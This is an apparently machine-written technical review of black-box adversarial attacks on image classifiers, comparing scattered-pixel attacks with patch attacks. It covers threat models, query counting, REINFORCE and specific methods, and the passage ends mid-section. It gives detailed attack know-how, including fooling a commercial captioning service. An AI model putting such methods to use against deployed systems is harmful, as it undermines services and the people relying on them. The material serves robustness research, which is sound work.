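# Black-box attacks on image classifiers that change a few scattered pixels, compared with patch attacks

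## What the attacker may change, see and spend

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while a person still recognises what it shows. In much of the research, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In a sparse attack, the attacker changes only a small part of the image, but as strongly as he likes. The changed pixels may lie anywhere in a scattered-pixel attack, whereas in a patch attack they form one contiguous region, usually a square.

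A black-box attacker cannot look inside the classifier. He sends it images, each of which counts as a query, and reads its outputs. The difficulty of the attack depends on how many pixels he may change, how much of each output he sees and how many queries he can make.

### Scores, labels and gradients

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three channel values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 1. For an image $x$, the classifier computes a score $f_r(x)$ for every class $r$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores may be logits, which are the raw outputs of the network's last layer, or probabilities, which are positive, sum to one and are computed from the logits by the softmax function. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so both give the same prediction. Most experiments use one of two public datasets, ImageNet or CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and experimenters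 usually resize its photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Attackers differ first in what they know. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the network's structure and trained weights. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which show the direction to change each channel value to lower the true class's score. White-box attacks are included here only for comparison. A score-based attacker sees only the network's scores. A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class; papers also call this setting decision-based or hard-label. The difference between these last two settings is large in practice. If a change lowers the probability of the true class from 0.90 to 0.85, the score-based attacker can tell that it helped, but the label-only attacker sees the same label as before and learns very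 little.

Real services often fall in between. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that many commercial interfaces return scores for only the few most likely classes. They also give reasons for counting queries: providers limit the rate of requests, requests cost money, and a long run of near-identical images may arouse suspicion. An exception is an attacker who has the model on his own hardware, encrypted inside a secure enclave, and can query it as often as he wants without seeing the weights.

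Black-box attackers can also use a transfer attack, in which they build adversarial examples on their own substitute model and hope that the target model makes the same mistake. This requires a good substitute but few or no queries, so the results are not directly comparable with those of a query-based search that has no substitute.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can therefore succeed with any of 999 classes. Some papers count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the true label, others if it differs from the prediction on the clean image. The two definitions agree for images that the classifier originally got right.

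### The attack as an optimisation problem

The quantity that a score-based attacker most naturally pushes down is the margin, the score of the true class $y$ minus the highest other score:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x').$$

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 0.70, "dog" 0.20 and everything else less. For a photograph of a cat the margin is 0.50. Once it falls below zero, some other class has overtaken "cat" and the untargeted attack has succeeded. The attacker's problem is then

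$$\min_{x'} \; m(x') \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ differing from } x \text{ in at most } k \text{ pixels},$$

with every channel value still between 0 and 1, and with at most $Q$ queries spent on the search. Here $k$ is the pixel budget and $Q$ the query budget. The attacker has no need of the true minimum. He can stop at the first image with a negative margin, and that is what most of these searches do.

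*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), a framework that applies one random search to both scattered pixels and patches, uses this margin for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks it minimises the cross-entropy of the target class, which falls as the probability of that class rises. Other untargeted attacks lower the probability of the true class, including *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which paints thin rectangles on the image. Lowering one of the two untargeted objectives usually lowers the other, but they can rank candidate images differently. For example, one image of a cat might score 0.45 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", while another scores 0.30 for "cat" and 0.10 for each of seven other classes. The second has the lower probability for "cat", but only the first fools the classifier, and only the margin ranks it as the better candidate.

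Several older attacks instead look for the smallest number of changed pixels that causes a mistake. They tend to use more queries than attacks that take $k$ as given and change all $k$ pixels, but much of the difference comes from their different goals.

In either form the attacker has to choose the pixel set (the positions of the changed pixels) and the colours to put there. The positions make the problem awkward. An equal blend of two allowed images may contain up to $2k$ changed pixels, so a straight path between two allowed images can leave the allowed set. A single step can also be large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) considers an image of $N$ pixels and $C$ channels and notes that one changed pixel may move across the full range of values in every channel. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and even a white-box attacker cannot assume that it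 still holds over a jump of that size.

### Scattered pixels, patches and frames

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. A scattered-pixel attacker with $k = 50$ may change any 50 of them, which gives roughly $10^{170}$ possible sets of pixels, not counting the choice of colours. A 20 by 20 patch fits into the image in only 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions, so nearly all of the attacker's freedom is in choosing the colours of its 400 pixels. Croce and colleagues also study adversarial frames, which are borders of fixed width around the image. With a frame, the attacker can choose only the colours.

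Some papers give the budget as a number of pixels, others as the side length of a square or a percentage of the image area. For a 224 by 224 image, these budgets convert as follows, with percentage budgets rounded down to whole pixels.

| Budget | Pixels | Share of image | Side of a square of equal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered pixels | 50 | 0.10% | 7.1 |
| 150 scattered pixels | 150 | 0.30% | 12.2 |
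| 20 by 20 patch | 400 | 0.80% | 20 |
| 1% of the area | 501 | 1.00% | 22.4 |
| 2% of the area | 1,003 | 2.00% | 31.7 |
| 40 by 40 patch | 1,600 | 3.19% | 40 |
| Frame 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | 3.54% | 42.1 |

The usual small patch, 20 by 20, has eight times as many pixels as the usual small scattered budget of 50, and 1% of the image area is ten times that budget. Comparing the two therefore favours the patch on area. At equal area, the scattered attack has the advantage in principle, because every 20 by 20 patch is also a set of 400 pixels. An attacker who may scatter 400 pixels can make every change the patch attacker can, and more. He may not find a successful image in fewer queries, though, because he also has far more possibilities to search.

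Area shares also need care when comparing datasets. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so one pixel covers the same share of it as 49 pixels do of an ImageNet-size image. Care is needed within a dataset too, because an area budget may not apply to each image separately. In *STROKE*, the search stops adding rectangles when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches the threshold, so a single image may exceed it. Gupta and colleagues therefore call their 1% and 2% settings nominal.

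### Two ways of counting L0

Papers on sparse attacks usually report the size of a change as its L0 norm, the number of entries that differ between the original image and the altered one. An "entry" can mean either a pixel or a single colour channel of a pixel, so changing five pixels in all three channels gives an L0 norm of 5 if pixels are counted and 15 if channels are.

*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) defines L0 as the number of non-zero elements in the perturbation, which counts each changed colour channel of a pixel separately. Its comparison lists the one-pixel attack, the earliest method tested, with an L0 norm of 15. That probably means five changed pixels with three channels each, rather than 15 pixels.

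Dividing the channel count by three does not always give the pixel count. An attacker may change only a pixel's red value, which adds one to the channel count, or set a channel to the value it already had, which adds nothing. A channel count of 150 therefore means that between 50 and 150 pixels changed. The pixel count will be close to 50 if the attack overwrites whole pixels, as most of these attacks do.

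Whether the budget counts pixels or channels also affects what the attacker may do. He can change up to 150 channel values with a budget of 50 pixels, but only 50 with a budget of 50 channels, though he may spread those over 50 different pixels. Croce and colleagues treat the two as separate threat models and warn against comparing them directly. To run their search with a channel budget, they treat the image as a grey one with three times as many pixels, 150,528 instead of 50,176.

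### Success rate, robust accuracy and mean queries

Success rate is the share of attacked images, all initially classified correctly, that the classifier gets wrong after an attack within both budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Some papers report its complement, robust error. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 test images and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 80, the success rate is 75%, robust accuracy is 20% and robust error is 80%. Robust error includes the 20 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it is not directly comparable to another paper's success rate.

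Many of the experiments use 500 or 1,000 images. With 500 images, a measured success rate of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A gap of one or two points between attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the experimenters ran both on the same images and compared the results image by image.

Query counts mislead more easily, because somebody has to decide how many queries to count for a failed attack. In an invented example, two attacks are tested on the same ten images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on eight images after 100 queries each and fails on the other two. Attack B also takes 100 queries on each of those eight images, but succeeds on the other two after 5,000 queries each.

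| | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures counted at 10,000 | Median, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 100 | 2,080 | 100 |
| Attack B | 100% | 1,080 | 1,080 | 100 |

B never does worse than A on any image, but its mean query count over successes is almost eleven times as high, entirely because that mean includes the two hard images on which only B succeeded. Counting each failure at the full query limit ranks the two attacks correctly. Croce and colleagues compute their patch statistics over all images for this reason. Gupta and colleagues also count failed attacks at the full limit in their main results, and report the success-only figures in a supplement.

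The weakness of the all-images mean is that it depends on the limit $Q$. If $Q$ is raised to 20,000 and A still fails on the same two images, its mean rises from 2,080 to 4,080 even though its successes are unchanged. An attack that gives up early gets a lower mean, because its failures use fewer than $Q$ queries. A mean number of queries is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate, the limit and the rule for counting failures. Mahmood and Rathbun point out more broadly that success rates from different papers are comparable only when the attackers worked under the same constraints. Suya and colleagues found that some published claims of superiority did not hold once they gave the older attack the same access as the new one.

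### Rewards, policies and the REINFORCE rule

Some attackers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to raise its expected reward, to decide where to put pixels. An action might be "set the pixel at row 40, column 112 to white", and the reward might be the resulting drop in the probability of the true class. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action. Here it is a neural network that takes the image as input, and the program adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$.

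The oldest and simplest way to adjust them comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. The program draws an action $a$ from the policy $\pi_\theta$, observes the reward $r$ and updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make action $a$ more probable. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The baseline $b$ is often a running average of past rewards, and it must not depend on the action just drawn. An action becomes more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if its reward is below it.

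The rule can be used in a black-box attack because the gradient in this formula is that of the attacker's own policy, which the attacker can compute without access to the classifier's gradient. For a fixed image, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,r(a)$ over all actions. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient equals the average of $r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ over actions drawn from the policy. The classifier affects this average only through the reward $r(a)$. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to that gradient when all parameters share one learning rate.

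For example, a policy might choose between changing pixel A and pixel B, using a single weight $\theta$ that gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At the start $\theta = 0$, so each pixel has probability 0.5. Changing A earns a reward of 0.4, changing B earns nothing, and the learning rate is 1. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 if the policy draws A and −0.5 if it draws B. Without a baseline, drawing A raises $\theta$ by 0.2 and the probability of A to 0.55, while drawing B changes nothing. If the average reward, 0.2, is subtracted as a baseline, drawing A raises $\theta$ by 0.1. Drawing B also raises it by 0.1, because both the reward minus the baseline and the gradient are negative. The average step is 0.1 in both versions, but with the baseline the step is the same whichever pixel is drawn. Williams's theory gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, though he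 reports a general belief that comparing rewards with a running estimate works better.

Here the reward follows a single action, so the method is a one-step version of REINFORCE, which is the form Song and colleagues use. When a program takes several actions in a row, the update adds up one such term per action and replaces $r$ with the return, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, usually with later rewards given less weight. In an attack, each reward requires at least one query to the classifier, so the queries used to train the policy on an image count towards the same budget $Q$ as the search itself.

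## 2016 to 2020: single pixels, drawn curves and learned patches

Black-box attacks using scattered pixels and black-box attacks using patches both began in 2016. For the next four years researchers developed them separately, testing them on different networks with different budgets and stopping rules. By 2020 patches looked like the practical choice for large images and scattered pixels for small ones.

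### The first scattered-pixel searches

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) first tests whether changing a single pixel can make a network err. The experiment picks a pixel at random, sets each of its channels to a fixed magnitude $p$ while keeping the original sign, and checks whether the predicted label changes. Channel values can be negative because the networks take normalised images, whose values lie on both sides of zero, usually within a few units of it. With $p = 100$, changing one randomly chosen pixel in a CIFAR-10 image changed the prediction almost 80% of the time. No image file can hold such a value, so this result shows more about how networks respond to impossible inputs than about what an attacker could do to a real service.

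Their second attack, a local search, keeps every value within the valid range. It needs the probability of the true class and works in rounds:

1. Choose 10% of the image's pixels at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, make a copy of the current image in which only that pixel has changed strongly, and query the classifier.
3. Take the five pixels whose change lowered the probability of the true class most, and alter all five in the current image.
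4. If the classifier is still right, take as new candidates all pixels within five rows and columns of those five, leaving out any pixel altered in the last 30 rounds. Return to step 2, for at most 150 rounds.

The search does not optimise the colour of the changed pixels. Step 3 multiplies each channel value by 1.5, and results outside the range wrap round to the other end. If the range is −2 to 2, a value of 1.6 becomes 2.4 and wraps round to −1.6, while 0.4 only moves to 0.6. Step 2 uses a different and often larger change, so the effect measured there is only a guide to the effect of the final change. The attacker also keeps all five changes without checking that they help in combination.

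On CIFAR-10, the local search raised one network's error from 16.5% to 97.9% by changing an average of about 33 pixels per image, or 3.2%. Assuming the images that the network misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of the images it had classified correctly. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives a success rate of 85% for VGG CNN-S, with about 216 pixels changed, but only 48% for the deeper VGG-19, with about 276.

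Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report no query counts, only an upper bound of 500 candidates per round after the first. On a 224 by 224 image, the first round alone takes about 5,000 queries. The average successful attack on VGG CNN-S changed 216 pixels, which takes about 43 rounds at five pixels per round, so it may have needed up to 26,000 queries. They also compared the pixels the search chose with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by the size of the classifier's gradient. They found 23% of the chosen pixels in the top tenth of the map, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

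### Differential evolution for a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, also changed a single pixel, but they allowed only valid colours and searched for position and colour together. They used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and builds new ones from the differences between existing ones. The method needs only a score for each candidate, not a gradient.

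Here a candidate is a list of five numbers: column, row, red, green and blue. To attack with three pixels, one joins three such lists together. The search starts with 400 candidates. It draws their positions uniformly over the image and their colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In every generation, each candidate $x_i$ gets a rival, its child:

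$$c_i = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}), \qquad F = 0.5,$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are three different members of the population, chosen at random. Suppose they are (10, 20, 200, 30, 40), (18, 12, 90, 250, 10) and (14, 16, 50, 150, 110). Half the difference between the second and the third is (2, −2, 20, 50, −50). Adding this to the first gives a pixel at column 12, row 18 with the colour (220, 80, −10), and the program has to raise the blue value to 0. Early on, the candidates lie far apart and the steps are large. As the population gathers around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. (The formula as printed in the paper has a plus sign inside the brackets, presumably by mistake. With a plus, the child in this example would land in row 34 of an image that has only 32.)

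In the selection step, the program paints the child's pixel into the original image, queries the classifier and compares the child's score with that of candidate $i$. It keeps whichever does better. The program makes this greedy choice separately for each of the 400 places in the population, so one good candidate cannot quickly crowd out the others. Su and colleagues omit crossover, a step in which most versions of the method mix the child's numbers with its parent's.

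For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the search tries to raise the probability of the target class and stops early once it exceeds 50%. On ImageNet, the search tries to lower the probability of the true class and stops early once it falls below 5%. A search that doesn't reach its threshold runs for 100 generations of 400 queries, about 40,000 in all. The search averaged 12,400 to 20,000 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on ImageNet.

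The attack's best-known success rates, between 63.5% and 72.9% on the three CIFAR-10 networks, come from a version of the test set made for a Kaggle competition. That version contains rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged images, and the sample included some that the networks already misclassified. The attackers also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked, which allowed them up to 360,000 queries per image. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, one untargeted run per image succeeded for 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images on the three networks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up with the same search settings, also uses only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

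The higher figures spread more widely. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, quotes a success rate of 70.97%, and others wrote that one pixel fools most CIFAR-10 images. For undamaged images, the success rate is closer to a third. With three or five pixels, the attack succeeded much more often, on about 86% of the Kaggle images.

It is also unclear how much of the success on the Kaggle images came from differential evolution. Trying 100 random pixels in random colours fooled the first two networks on 49.7% and 41.7% of images, while differential evolution fooled them on 68.7% and 72.9%. The gap was much wider on the third, a VGG network, at 15.6% against 63.5%. Su and colleagues state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, but they describe only 100 random trials, and a single evolutionary run makes 40,000 queries. The comparison does show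 that an attacker could find a sensitive pixel in many of these images by random guessing.

The one-pixel attack succeeded less often on large images. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, it succeeded on 16% of 150 images, with a 95% margin of error of about six points. Each image had 51,529 pixels (227 by 227), so 40,000 queries could not test every pixel in even one colour. The low rate could mean that few of the images had a pixel that would work, or that the search missed pixels that would have worked.

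### Testing every pixel, or searching over curves

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, tested every pixel. Their score-based attack, CornerSearch, looks for the smallest number of pixels that changes the prediction. It considers only eight colours per pixel: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. The attack is named after the corners of the colour cube, which are these eight colours, with each channel either 0 or 1.

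In the first phase, CornerSearch tests each of these changes separately, with one query per change. That takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 image. If any single change causes a mistake, the attack stops. Otherwise, CornerSearch ranks the changes once for every wrong class, by how far each raises that class's score towards that of the predicted class. It also ranks them once by how far each lowers the margin.

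In the second phase the program combines changes. It takes the best $N$ of a ranking, typically 100, and draws $k$ of them at random, with a preference for the top of the list. The probability of drawing the change in place $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2},$$

which for $N = 100$ is about 2% for the first place and 0.01% for the last. It applies the drawn changes together and queries the result, 1,000 times for each ranking. If nothing works, it raises $k$ by one and draws again. With ten classes this adds up to 10,000 queries for every value of $k$.

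CornerSearch does not use combinations that nearly worked to guide later draws. Every draw relies on the effects measured in the first phase, when it changed each pixel alone, and two changes that help separately may do little together. Croce and Hein considered fixing the best pixel and then measuring all the others again, but rejected this because it would take too much computation and depend too heavily on a good first choice. Their design also lets the program send queries in large batches, which saves time but does not reduce the number of queries.

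On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images, and half of the successful attacks changed two pixels or fewer. Croce and Hein also used another CIFAR-10 network to trace how such a small change can affect the prediction. The attack altered 0.21% of the input values on average, but 19% of the values in the last hidden layer changed. Each layer combines values from a neighbourhood of the layer before, so the effect of one pixel spreads through the network.

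CornerSearch also worked on large images. Croce and Hein attacked a ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, on a version of ImageNet that groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones. CornerSearch succeeded on 93% of 89 images, with a median of 50 changed pixels. SparseFool, a white-box attack, succeeded on all of them but needed a median of 101. With broad classes, mistaking one breed of dog for another doesn't count as a success, so the task was probably harder than on ordinary ImageNet. However, CornerSearch was very slow, averaging 953 seconds per image, and needed a very large number of queries. After the 401,408 queries of the first phase, the algorithm as printed makes another 9,000 for each value of $k$, or about 440,000 more by the time it reaches 50 pixels.

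Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, kept differential evolution and made the search space smaller. Fifty free pixels have 250 parameters, two for the position and three for the colour of each. In their attack, which later papers call ScratchThat, the attacker draws a line or curve across the image in one colour and searches only over its shape and colour. A straight line has seven parameters, the coordinates of its two ends and a colour. A curve has ten. It is a Bézier curve, which starts at a point $P_0$, ends at $P_2$ and bends towards a third point $P_1$:

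$$B(t) = \frac{(1-t)^2 P_0 + 2t(1-t)\,W P_1 + t^2 P_2}{(1-t)^2 + 2t(1-t)\,W + t^2}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

ScratchThat describes a curve with ten parameters, however long the curve is. Six give the coordinates of its three points, one is the weight $W$, and three set the colour. A larger $W$ pulls the curve closer to $P_1$. The changed pixels are connected, as in a patch, but the curve is thin enough to cross much of the image, so ScratchThat falls between scattered-pixel attacks and patch attacks.

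The curve attack by Jere and colleagues uses a population of 50 and at most 50 generations, so it can make up to 2,500 queries on a CIFAR-10 image. One curve reached a chosen target class on 66% of images, after 711 queries on average, and covered 4.1% of the pixels, or about 42. Three curves raised the success rate to 92% and the coverage to 7.5%. On ImageNet, targeted attacks did not converge, so they switched to an untargeted objective that spreads the probability as evenly as possible over all classes. Two curves then succeeded on 70% of 100 images and covered only 0.7% of the pixels, but needed 30,472 queries on average. Two straight lines did much worse, with a success rate of 33% in the table of results, though the text gives 60% in one place and 30% in another.

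The paper's headline figure for ImageNet, a targeted success rate of 98.8%, comes from a different experiment, in which the curves stay in their random starting positions and the attacker optimises a separate colour for every pixel along them, including values below 0 and above 1. A program can feed such values straight into the network, but an uploaded image can't contain them.

Jere and colleagues also compare their attack with the one-pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 network. One curve succeeded on 75.8% of images within 2,500 queries, while they quote 5.63% for the one-pixel attack within 20,000. That figure is close to the 6% Su and colleagues report for reaching a given target class, not to their untargeted results. The curve also covered about 39 pixels, so much of the gap may come from changing more pixels rather than using fewer parameters.

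They did show that the attack works against a commercial service, Microsoft's image captioning. With three scratches and at most 2,500 queries, they lowered the service's confidence in its caption for a photograph of an airliner from 0.87 to 0.25, and the service captioned one altered version as people flying kites. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, worked against thin lines on large images. It restored the right label for every ImageNet image they tried, but for only 48% of the CIFAR-10 images. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) developed the idea further with another optimiser.

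### From printed stickers to a dictionary of textures

Patches first became widely known through a white-box attack. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work on any scene, without knowledge of the photograph it would appear in. They trained one patch $p$ by gradient descent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\right)\right],$$

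where $A$ pastes the patch into an image $x$ at location $l$ after a random rotation or scaling $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the class they want. In their demonstration a network classifies a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it predicts "toaster" with 99% confidence. Their explanation is that a classifier must give a single label to a scene with several objects, and so learns to pick out the most conspicuous one. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

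A patch that has to work everywhere must be larger than one made for a single image and position. Making it also requires gradients, at least from a substitute model. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on a defence against patches, describes LaVAN, another patch attack of the same period, as white-box too.

Without gradients, an attacker cannot easily choose the colours of several hundred pixels in a patch. Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard avoided this problem in 2016 by using single-colour rectangles and searching only over their positions and shapes. They used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a form of random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate. In *PatchAttack* (2020), Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues re-ran this attack with three grey rectangles. It caused mistakes on nearly every image, but the rectangles covered 17 to 20% of the picture. In targeted attacks they covered about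 70% and still produced the chosen class on less than a quarter of images on average, because a plain rectangle can hide the original object but contains nothing that resembles the chosen class.

Yang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a stock of ready-made textures, 30 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They built it in advance, using the ImageNet training images and VGG-19, a network that was not among their targets:

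1. For each training image, they used Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions contribute to a network's prediction, to find the part that matters for the class, and masked the rest.
2. They recorded the activations of four layers of VGG-19 and computed a Gram matrix for each. An entry of this matrix is large if two features tend to be active at the same places. The matrix does not record where those places are, so it describes a texture and not the layout of an object.
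3. For each class they grouped the resulting descriptions into 30 clusters with the k-means algorithm and kept the cluster centres.
4. For each centre, they started from random noise and adjusted an image over 10,000 steps until its Gram matrices matched.

Building this dictionary takes no queries to the target, but it requires labelled examples of the target's classes and a network trained on them. The attacker therefore has more information than someone who knows only the classifier's outputs. The method borrows from transfer attacks in this respect, and PatchAttack's query counts do not include the work of building the dictionary.

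### How PatchAttack places a patch

The attack that uses textures is called the Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA). Its patches are squares of a fixed size, and each is defined by five numbers: the row and column of its position in the image, the index of its texture, and the row and column at which it is cut from that texture. The last three numbers determine the colours of perhaps a thousand pixels. In a targeted attack, the textures come from the target class's set of 30.

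The policy consists of an LSTM (a network that handles a sequence one step at a time and retains some memory of earlier steps) followed by one fully connected layer. At each step it gives a probability to every option for the next decision, and the program draws one of them. Because the LSTM takes account of the earlier decisions, the best texture can depend on where the patch will go. After the fifth decision, the program pastes the patch into the image, queries the classifier and computes a single reward:

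$$r = \begin{cases} \ln y' & \text{in a targeted attack,} \\ \ln(1 - y) & \text{in an untargeted attack,} \end{cases}$$

where $y'$ is the probability of the target class and $y$ that of the true class. It then updates the policy by REINFORCE with a baseline, applying the same reward to all five decisions.

The logarithm matters most at the start, when the classifier is confident. Lowering the probability of the true class from 0.99 to 0.98 raises the untargeted reward by 0.69, while lowering it from 0.50 to 0.49 raises it by only 0.02. Without the logarithm, both steps would raise the reward by 0.01, giving the policy little guidance early on. Mahmood and Rathbun instead give the untargeted reward as $\ln(y' - y)$, where $y'$ is the probability of another class. This is undefined while the true class is ahead, so it cannot guide the policy towards a first misclassification.

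The program trains a policy to place one patch on one image. Training stops when the logarithm of the reward changes by less than 0.0001 on average over three consecutive iterations. If the classifier is still right, the program keeps the patch and trains a new policy to place a second one, and so on up to a set number of patches. The program starts training from scratch on each image, so the reported queries include all of the training.

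Yang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning without textures, in their Monochrome Patch Attack. One policy chooses the corners and colours of three rectangles, and the reward penalises area because the policy could otherwise cover the whole image. TPA needs no such penalty because its patches cannot grow. The results below are for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with limits of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. The network's accuracy before the attack was 72.8%.

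| Attack | Untargeted: robust accuracy | Area | Mean queries | Targeted: success rate | Area | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, random search | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Coloured rectangles, learned policy | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| TPA, patches of 2% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 983 | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| TPA, patches of 4% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
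| TPA, patches of 10% | not tested | | | 100.0% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

In the targeted attacks, success depended on texture. Coloured rectangles under a learned policy did hardly better than grey ones under random search, while TPA, which used textured patches, almost always reached the chosen class. Patches covering 10% of the image needed about a quarter as many queries as those covering 2%. But covering more of the image makes the classifier's mistake less surprising, since answering "leopard" when leopard texture fills 15% of the picture is easier to understand than an error caused by a single pixel.

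The tenfold drop in queries is less informative for untargeted attacks, because only TPA stops placing patches once it succeeds. The random search always draws all 10,000 samples and keeps the best. The policy for coloured rectangles gains reward by shrinking them even after the classifier has made a mistake, which probably explains why it used nearly its whole budget. The query counts for these two methods therefore do not show how soon they first fooled the network.

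Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, which could explain why TPA's textured patches succeed. If so, a network that relies more on shape should resist the attack. Yang and colleagues tested one that had been trained on images with randomly altered textures. TPA still cut its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.2%, using up to eight patches and about 1,000 queries on average. The patches may therefore work in some other way, or the shape-trained network may still depend on texture more than its makers hoped.

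Feature denoising, a defence designed against small changes to every pixel, did no better. TPA lowered the accuracy of a network with this defence from 61.6% to between 1.3% and 1.6% in fewer than 1,000 queries. Plain coloured rectangles lowered it to zero while covering 0.48% of the image on average, or about 240 pixels. This was less than a tenth of the area they needed on ResNet-50.

### Large images in 2020

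The table below gives results for ImageNet-size images, with all budgets in pixels. The figures for the local search and CornerSearch are estimates based on their settings, and the networks differ from row to row.

| Untargeted attack | Network | Pixels changed | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | AlexNet | 1 | 25,600 on average | 16% |
| Local search | VGG CNN-S | 216 on average | up to about 26,000 | 85% |
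| ScratchThat, two curves | ResNet-50 | about 350 | 30,472 on average | 70% |
| CornerSearch | ResNet-50, nine classes | 50 (median) | more than 401,408 in most cases | 93% |
| TPA, patches of 2% | ResNet-50 | about 1,560 on average | 983 on average | 99.6% |

TPA needed far fewer queries than any of the scattered-pixel attacks and almost never failed, but it changed about 30 times as many pixels as CornerSearch's median successful attack. It also had a dictionary built from the same kind of data the classifier was trained on. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have concluded from these papers that a few scattered pixels are enough only for small images, and that attacks on large images should change a bigger area with a learned patch.

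CornerSearch is the exception that casts doubt on this conclusion. In half of its successes on large images, it changed 50 pixels or fewer, about 0.1% of the image, so successful sets of that size were not rare. Nobody had yet shown how to find them with a few thousand queries. The older attacks used most of their queries to test pixels one at a time or to look for the smallest possible number of pixels, and none fixed the number of pixels at 50 and searched over sets of that size.

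## 2020 to 2022: one random search for scattered pixels and patches

Croce and colleagues first circulated their framework, Sparse-RS, in 2020 and published it in 2022. It fixes the number of changed pixels in advance and uses every query to test a complete set of that size. Because it also handles patches, it provided the first direct comparison of scattered pixels with a patch on the same networks.

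### Square Attack, the forerunner

Sparse-RS is a random search that tries a random change to its current image, queries the classifier and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Random search dates from the 1960s, and how well it works depends almost entirely on the kind of change it tries.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used random search in *Square Attack* for attacks that may change every pixel slightly. In their main ImageNet test, each channel value could move up or down by 0.05. The program starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts all of its pixels the same way within each channel. If the margin is lower, it keeps the new image. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

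The shape of the proposed changes greatly affected how many queries the attack needed. On ResNet-50 it averaged 73 queries with squares, 93 with other rectangles, and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered over the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation is that each value in a convolutional network's first layer depends on a small window of pixels, and a square fills more whole windows than any other shape of the same area.

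The squares in Square Attack are only the steps of the search, and the finished change covers the whole image. The experiment therefore does not show whether patches would beat scattered pixels when an attacker can change only 50 or 400 pixels.

### Swapping scattered pixels

The scattered-pixel version of Sparse-RS works as follows:

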